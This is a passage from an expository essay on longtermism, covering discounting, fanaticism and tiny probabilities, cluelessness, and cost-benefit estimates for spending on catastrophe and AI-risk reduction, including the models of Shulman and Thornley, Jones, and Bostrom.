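A zero rate also creates a mathematical problem if the future has no end. Two policies that produce endless happiness both have infinite totals, even if every generation is happier under one of them. Ramsey avoided this by assuming a maximum level of well-being, which he called bliss, and looking for the path with the smallest total shortfall from it.

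Another method is to add up the differences between two policies year by year. If one policy's running total moves ahead and stays ahead, it is better. This often works, but not always. Suppose policy A is better than policy B by 1 unit in the first year, worse by 2 in the second, better by 2 in the third, and so on. A's lead is then

1, −1, 1, −1, …

Neither policy ever stays ahead, so this method can't rank them.

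Tjalling Koopmans proved in 1960 that if a ranking of endless futures meets several plausible conditions, it must favor earlier well-being to some extent. With one further condition, it must discount later well-being at a constant rate. One of his conditions is that if two futures have the same first year, removing that year and moving everything else a year earlier shouldn't change which is better. Mogensen and Lloyd would reject this, since they think our priorities can change as people get closer to us.

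Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that treating generations equally conflicts with other natural requirements. Suppose that swapping the fortunes of two generations makes no difference, and that any improvement for any generation makes a future better. Then a benefit is equally good whether it goes to the first generation or the millionth, and it is always better than nothing. This contradicts the requirement that a benefit matter less and less as it moves further into the future, until it makes no difference.

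Someone who believes in equal treatment would reject that last requirement anyway. Diamond's more troubling result replaces it with a milder one, that tiny differences in every generation shouldn't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. No ranking of all endless futures can meet even this weaker set of requirements.

These results show that we have to give up equal treatment, a complete ranking or one of the other conditions. They don't show that later people matter less, or support a discount rate large enough to weaken longtermism. A rate of 10^-20 a year would keep the total finite for a constant population, but it would reduce the value of a billion years by far less than a millionth of one per cent. It would discount grave harms just as little.

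The problem also disappears if humanity is certain to end by some date, or if it faces a constant risk of extinction. At Stern's risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last about a thousand years on average, so the expected total would be finite if the population stayed constant. Mintz-Woo's *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) extends Stern's approach to other events that would make a policy irrelevant. Like Stern's, his discount rate can be positive without making anyone's well-being count for less, and it is just as unsuitable for judging policies that prevent extinction.

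## Tiny probabilities and effects no one can foresee

Someone can count every later life in full and still deny that those lives should dominate our choices. Suppose an action has a 10^-20 chance of securing 10^52 future lives. Its expected value is

10^52 × 10^-20 = 10^32 lives

This is 10^23 times as much as saving a billion people for certain. But anyone who takes the gamble will almost certainly let a billion people die for nothing, and many people reject any theory that recommends it.

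### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a puzzle about such gambles, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth more than any earthly reward. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal has a sensible answer at first, which is that the man is less likely to keep a bigger promise. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 10^18 extra happy days:

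10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days

Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

His mistake may have been to give one probability for promises of every size. If the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no promise is large enough to make the deal worthwhile. But this defence doesn't work against the version in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and claims no magic powers. He points to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future, and the size of that future doesn't depend on his honesty.

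Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good we could have for certain, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the certain good. In the paper's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that she should save the life, but he doesn't trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

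### Ignoring chances below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that we may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. He called this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton's reason is that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of independent gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a 10^-20 chance to come up.

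Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so the policy could still benefit the world as a whole. This requires a great many gambles. If each of the eight billion people alive took an independent gamble with a 10^-20 chance of success, the probability that any of them would succeed would be less than 1 in 10 billion. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough, but successes elsewhere wouldn't help anyone on Earth.

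Proposed thresholds vary enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, while Monton puts his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

| Chance | Counts under Buffon's threshold | Counts under Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate for AI: 1 in 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction-level asteroid impact this century: 1 in a million | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's illustrative cut in risk: 10^-8 | No | Yes |
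| The mugger keeping his promise: 10^-16 | No | No |
| The gamble on 10^52 lives: 10^-20 | No | No |

This objection doesn't apply to a 1% risk of extinction, which even Buffon would not ignore. It shouldn't apply to a risk of 1 in a million either. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each had a 1 in a million chance of crashing, there would be a crash about every ten days, and few people would want regulators to ignore that.

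However, the chance that one person's action makes the difference may be far smaller than the risk itself. The EA Forum wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* replies that working on existential risk is no more a Pascal's mugging than voting is. A single vote may have only a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, but many votes together do decide it. By contrast, even if everyone on Earth paid the mugger, the chance that he had magic powers and would use them to keep his promises would still be 10^-16. Petra Kosonen, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, also argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. The comparison with voting works if a large joint effort would noticeably reduce the risk, which is plausible for asteroids but disputed for AI.

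### How to group the outcomes

If we ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, the value of an offer depends on how finely we divide its outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine an offer of a 50% chance of ten happy years. Counted as one outcome, this is far above the threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and if we list them separately, the offer is worth nothing.

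The same problem affects risks that people face repeatedly. A 1 in a million chance of an asteroid impact this century is about 1 in 37 billion per day. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in a billion would take the danger seriously when planning for the century but ignore it when planning for a single day. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one.

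One solution, which *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends, is to combine similar outcomes before applying the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas suggest another, called tail discounting. Except to break ties, it ignores results so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and results so bad that the chance of doing at least that badly is below it. This handles the ten happy years correctly, but it makes the threshold itself absurdly important. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that fell just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one life that fell just above it. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances either leads to fanatical choices of its own or produces circular preferences.

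A more promising idea is to treat well-understood chances differently from numbers that only express our ignorance. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* draws this distinction. We know how a lottery produces a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, but Pascal makes up his 1 in 10 quadrillion. Most tiny probabilities in arguments about the far future are more like Pascal's. That is a good reason not to trust them, though a made-up number can also be too low.

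### Why every alternative has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of a hundred. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth of its value. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of giving them 10^50,000 years.

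Every trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the original. There are only three ways out:

- A "timid" theory rejects one of the trades, so at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- A "reckless" theory accepts that the last ticket is better than the first, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A non-transitive theory accepts every trade but denies that a chain of improvements must end in something better than its starting point.

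Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must do at least one of these. If a theory is never timid, we can lower the probability of winning in small steps until it is as close to zero as we like, with a big enough prize at each step to make the trade worthwhile. If "better than" is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the original certainty.

Timid theories have strange consequences. Some put an upper limit on how valuable a life can be. Suppose 10 billion happy years come very close to that limit, and you can choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first brings 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second brings 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and a second of misery on tails. Such a theory could rank the first bet higher because it avoids one second of misery. If the limit applies instead to the value of the whole world, the importance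 of helping poor people today could depend on how many good lives there have been in distant galaxies.

Infinite payoffs create a problem for reckless theories. If a tiny chance of a big enough finite payoff beats any certain good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must too. A reckless donor should therefore fund the positronium research ahead of asteroid defence, unless asteroid defence also raises the chance of an infinite payoff. Longtermists who rely on fanatical reasoning have to explain why they don't spend their money this way.

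Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it leads to worse absurdities. Suppose a woman who rejects it prefers a modest certain good to a tiny chance of a vast one. She cares about the total value of all history, and is very unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that, with enough uncertainty of the right kind, the gamble gives her a better chance of reaching every possible total, so she ought to prefer it. But she knows that if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life there had been, she would go back to preferring the certain good, whatever they found.

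This is a problem for people who reject fanaticism, but it may not be decisive. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither this argument nor the one about distant galaxies persuasive, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions might not. Beckstead and Thomas don't think any of the three ways out is comfortable. Calling an argument fanatical is therefore not enough to refute it, but longtermists also can't treat expected value as beyond dispute at probabilities like 10^-20.

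### Later events that cancel what we achieve

Some arguments for longtermism depend less obviously on such probabilities. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks whether the far future is so unpredictable that the near-term effects of our actions matter more. According to the Global Priorities Institute, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research to prevent pandemics would slightly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe.

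The research keeps making a difference only until some later event cancels it, such as extinction from another cause. The difference would also disappear if, after human extinction, another intelligent species would eventually have evolved and built a civilisation just as good. Let p be the increase in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, v(t) the yearly value of civilisation t years from now, and r the yearly rate of cancelling events. The expected gain, adding up all future years, is

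p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

The last factor is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the effect, so, like Stern's hazard rate, it doesn't make later lives count for less.

If civilisation never grows, the gain is p × v ÷ r. Tarsney uses a deliberately low value for p, about 2 × 10^-14. With ten billion people in good health, the research does more good than the health programmes only if

r < (2 × 10^-14 × 10^10) ÷ 10,000 = 2 × 10^-8 per year

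That is one cancelling event every 50 million years. But if people settle space in every direction, v(t) eventually grows with the cube of time, and the total is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Because of this growth, Tarsney's threshold with space settlement is as high as 1.3% a century.

Nobody knows what r is, and with space settlement, a tenfold lower rate makes the future about 10,000 times more valuable. Even if we give the lower rate only a 0.1% chance, it contributes about ten times as much expected value as the higher rate, which we think almost certain. The chance that both the research prevents a catastrophe and the lower rate is correct is only 2 × 10^-17, below Monton's threshold.

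This is why Tarsney's conclusions are mixed. He finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities, so someone who rejects fanaticism could accept his model and still fund the health programmes.

### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that we at least know whether an action helps. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves examines cases where we may not. Helping someone across a road delays the traffic slightly, which may change who is conceived that night and therefore all later history. But in such cases, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to think the change will be bad than good, so we can reasonably treat the possibilities as cancelling out.

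In complex cluelessness, we have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Malaria nets save children's lives, but they also affect population size, economic growth and politics for generations. Some of these effects are probably good and others bad, and together they may matter far more than the lives saved. Unlike the effects of the traffic delay, they aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. If the evidence leaves us with a wide range of probabilities, the expected value of buying nets could be anywhere from very positive to very negative.

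This problem applies to ordinary charity as much as to longtermism. It makes it harder to say that any particular action is best for the far future, but it doesn't justify ignoring the far future.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that few actions have far-future effects that are both large and predictable. He thinks the probability of an effect usually falls so quickly with its size that very large effects add little to expected value. He also thinks the chances of good and bad effects tend to cancel out. Even when an exceptional option exists, decision-makers may not know about it.

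Thorstad accepts some exceptions, such as the search for dangerous asteroids, and cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early work on detecting asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. So a philanthropist who can fund anything may find something with enormous expected benefits for the future, while a health minister choosing between two hospitals probably won't. Thorstad's argument limits how many decisions should be based on longtermism, but doesn't show that longtermism is wrong about all of them.

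Longtermists reply that preventing extinction is this kind of exception, because extinction is permanent. This is a good answer to the worry that effects fade, but it leaves open which actions make extinction less likely. A telescope that finds asteroids almost certainly helps, but AI safety research might prevent a disaster or might make companies confident enough to build dangerous systems sooner. We may be clueless about which of these effects is larger.

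### When caution seems to favour extinction

The reply also depends on survival being better than extinction. In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person might have reason to hasten extinction, because a surviving humanity could have a terrible future.

Risk aversion here means giving extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. In Lara Buchak's theory, we start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A simple function is the square of that chance. If extinction is the worst outcome, this weighting strengthens the case for preventing it, because raising the chance of survival from 83% to 84% raises its square by about 1.7 percentage points rather than 1.

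The result can reverse if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 5% chance of vast happiness, worth 100, and a 1% chance of vast misery, worth −100. Otherwise the future is ordinary, and its value is close to zero by comparison. Extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is +4, but its risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.05² × 100 ≈ −1.7

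A person this averse to risk would prefer extinction, although vast happiness is five times as likely as vast misery.

The numbers are only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance of vast misery is 0.1%, survival is slightly better than extinction. Risk aversion also gives us a strong reason to make terrible futures less likely. In the example, removing the chance of vast misery would raise the value of survival to +0.25, above that of extinction, so a risk-averse person who could do this should prefer it to ending humanity.

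In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao rejects risk aversion in moral decisions more generally. He treats each decision as part of a long series and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would then want to maximise expected value every time. This is persuasive for choices such as which medical treatments to fund, where good and bad luck even out over many cases, but much less so for extinction, because humanity has only one future and nothing can compensate for a bad result.

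A more direct objection to hastening extinction is that it would probably violate people's rights, by killing them or stopping them from having children. Pettigrew's calculation only compares outcomes, so it gives no reason to set those rights aside. But a right not to be killed doesn't oblige anyone to pay for asteroid defence, so a risk-averse person could respect those rights and still see no reason, as far as future generations are concerned, to prevent extinction.

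## Whether reducing the risk pays for people alive now

Someone who gives the far future no weight can still want governments to prevent extinction, because it would kill the 8.2 billion people alive now. The question is how much it is worth paying to protect them.

### Making happy people

In a line that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Philosophers call views like this person-affecting, because they hold that the value of an outcome depends on what it does to particular people. On such a view, if a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody has missed out. Johann Frick, another philosopher, compares happiness to promises. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make more just to keep them. He thinks we likewise have reason to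 make people happy if they exist, but that this gives us no reason to create them.

On the strictest version, only people alive now count, and extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. This reverses Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. The difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is 99 times as great as the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Later catastrophes also count for less. One in 2120 would kill almost nobody alive today, so much of the 1 in 6 risk that Ord estimates for the whole century would hardly count.

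Milder versions give possible people some weight, so a large enough future could still lead to the longtermist conclusion. The strict version is therefore the better test of whether the case for reducing the risk holds without counting the far future.

### The cost-benefit calculation

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

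Now suppose a programme lowers the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone in the United States by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth

333 million people × 0.001 × $10 million ≈ $3.3 trillion

If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, it is worth

333 million people × 0.000001 × $10 million ≈ $3.3 billion

Shulman and Thornley develop this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. They use Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI over the next hundred years, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if it stays constant. They conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

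Their proposed measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The costs they list add up to about $320 billion over ten years, with about $300 billion for pandemics and $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. They budget $400 billion.

They assume that all this would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, at least 5/9 of them would die in such a catastrophe. With a population of 330 million, the measures save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley then choose values that work against their own conclusion, using the Department of Transportation's lowest value of a life, $7 million, and discounting at 7% a year for ten years:

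181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is well above the cost of $400 billion. Each American would pay about $1,200 for a reduction in risk worth about $1,960. Around 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if people born later are left out. With the values Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

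The discount rate matters much less here than for the far future, because even at 7% a year, ten years of discounting only halves the benefit.

The programme can pass this test without being the best way to save lives. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million people worldwide in expectation, at a cost of up to $80,000 each, whereas malaria nets save a life for about $3,500. The argument is therefore much stronger for governments, which already spend millions of dollars to save one citizen, than for donors who care equally about everyone alive.

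### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches much larger sums for AI alone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

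In his model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People divide their income between consumption and safety, and he gives no weight to future generations. The table shows how the best level of safety spending changes as he varies one assumption at a time.

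| Assumptions | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it, but in 65% it was best to spend at least 1%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones said in the interview that he couldn't give an exact figure, but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

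The economist Danial Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid-19. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he points out that the pandemic's deaths and the costs of fighting it were clear, while it is much less clear what investing in AI safety would involve. This is a serious problem for Jones's larger figures, because nobody has a list of safety projects that could usefully absorb 16% of GDP.

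### The estimates still matter

The simple calculation multiplies the number of people by the reduction in risk, so a reduction a thousand times smaller gives a benefit a thousand times smaller. Shulman and Thornley assume that a $400 billion programme would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the risk they assume for the decade. If the true risk is ten times lower and the programme still removes a twentieth of it, the benefit falls from $646 billion to about $65 billion, which is less than the programme costs. With their cautious values, the programme breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

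They support the 0.1 figure with a thought experiment about a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 and differ only in the things we are unsure about. They find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment explains what the figure means but provides no evidence for it, so the critics' question of whether such probabilities can be justified applies here too.

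Jones's answers also depend on whose estimate of the risk we use. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 0.05% a decade if we spread it evenly. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade. With Jones's other baseline values, it is best to spend nothing if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%, so the superforecasters' estimate justifies no spending, while the experts' justifies spending between 5% and 6% of GDP every year. His random runs don't capture this disagreement well. He drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1%.

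The case for preparing for pandemics is less vulnerable because it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, the country should be willing to spend $32 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this would mean preventing one in five. The proposed pandemic measures would cost less than $32 billion a year. We still have to judge how well they would work, but researchers can study that using ordinary outbreaks.

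### What longtermists say is missing

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to campaign for this kind of policy because they think voters would reject the alternative, which is basing policy on the overwhelming moral importance of future generations. A government that did so could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, even if the colonies barely reduced the risk.

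Shulman and Thornley also argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as policy that gives the far future great weight. The best measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and each one leaves less risk for the others to remove. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, though they don't estimate how much risk would remain.

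The calculation leaves out the chance that refuges would allow humanity to recover. A bunker that shelters a few thousand people might make recovery possible, but it would save almost none of those alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Someone who accepts strong longtermism would want to spend much more.

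Ord thinks that, on many moral views, it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity, because of what that generation owes to the past as well as the future that would be lost. A cost-benefit analysis based on deaths leaves this out, since it counts the last death the same as any other.

Beard and Kaczmarek consider a position between strict neutrality and longtermism, on which future well-being counts, but less than present well-being. They argue that discounting mostly weakens the case for making a distant future slightly better. Without a discount, a loss of 0.01% of well-being in 100,000 years might outweigh the loss of half of all well-being today. With a discount, people have less reason to pursue small gains in the distant future, and ensuring that humanity has a future at all becomes relatively more important. People would also have less reason to rush towards advanced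 technology for the sake of an enormous later population, and Beard and Kaczmarek think that rush causes many existential risks.

They are right about priorities, but they also call the weakening of the case for reducing existential risk "relatively small and unimportant", which is true only for some purposes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future is worth about 100 years, so cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth a tenth of a year of everyone's life, or about 820 million years in total. That is a lot, but the same cut would be worth ten million times more if humanity were otherwise sure to last a billion years and later lives counted in full.

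### When safety costs lives

Some safety measures have drawbacks besides the money spent on them. Strict regulation of new technology could delay cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley recommend several nuclear measures but acknowledge that experts disagree about their likely effects. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway, so the spending model leaves out this effect.

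*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an earlier paper, is about the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction. In its example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption to the average American, so the yearly risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% growth, so it is worth continuing to use AI. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption to them.

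How soon that happens depends on η, the term in the Ramsey formula for how fast extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, people should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times the consumption. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start, because the loss from that risk is 12%. Counting future people doesn't change these answers, because in the model they gain from growth in the same proportion as they lose from extinction. An extension of *The AI Dilemma* for effective altruists shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

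Longer lives strengthen that case. In Jones's model, people should accept much larger risks if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this idea furthest. He counts only people who already exist, and assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence but 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

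(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This result depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. If people discounted their own future years at 3%, it would be about 44% even with the longer lives. Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while safety research gradually lowers the risk. He finds that the best delay is often a few years, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. One objection raised there is that existing people also care about their children and about the world continuing after them. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him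 before he reaches 65, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's argument shows that giving the far future no weight doesn't automatically favour caution. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of them, a reduction of less than 0.08 percentage points would be enough.
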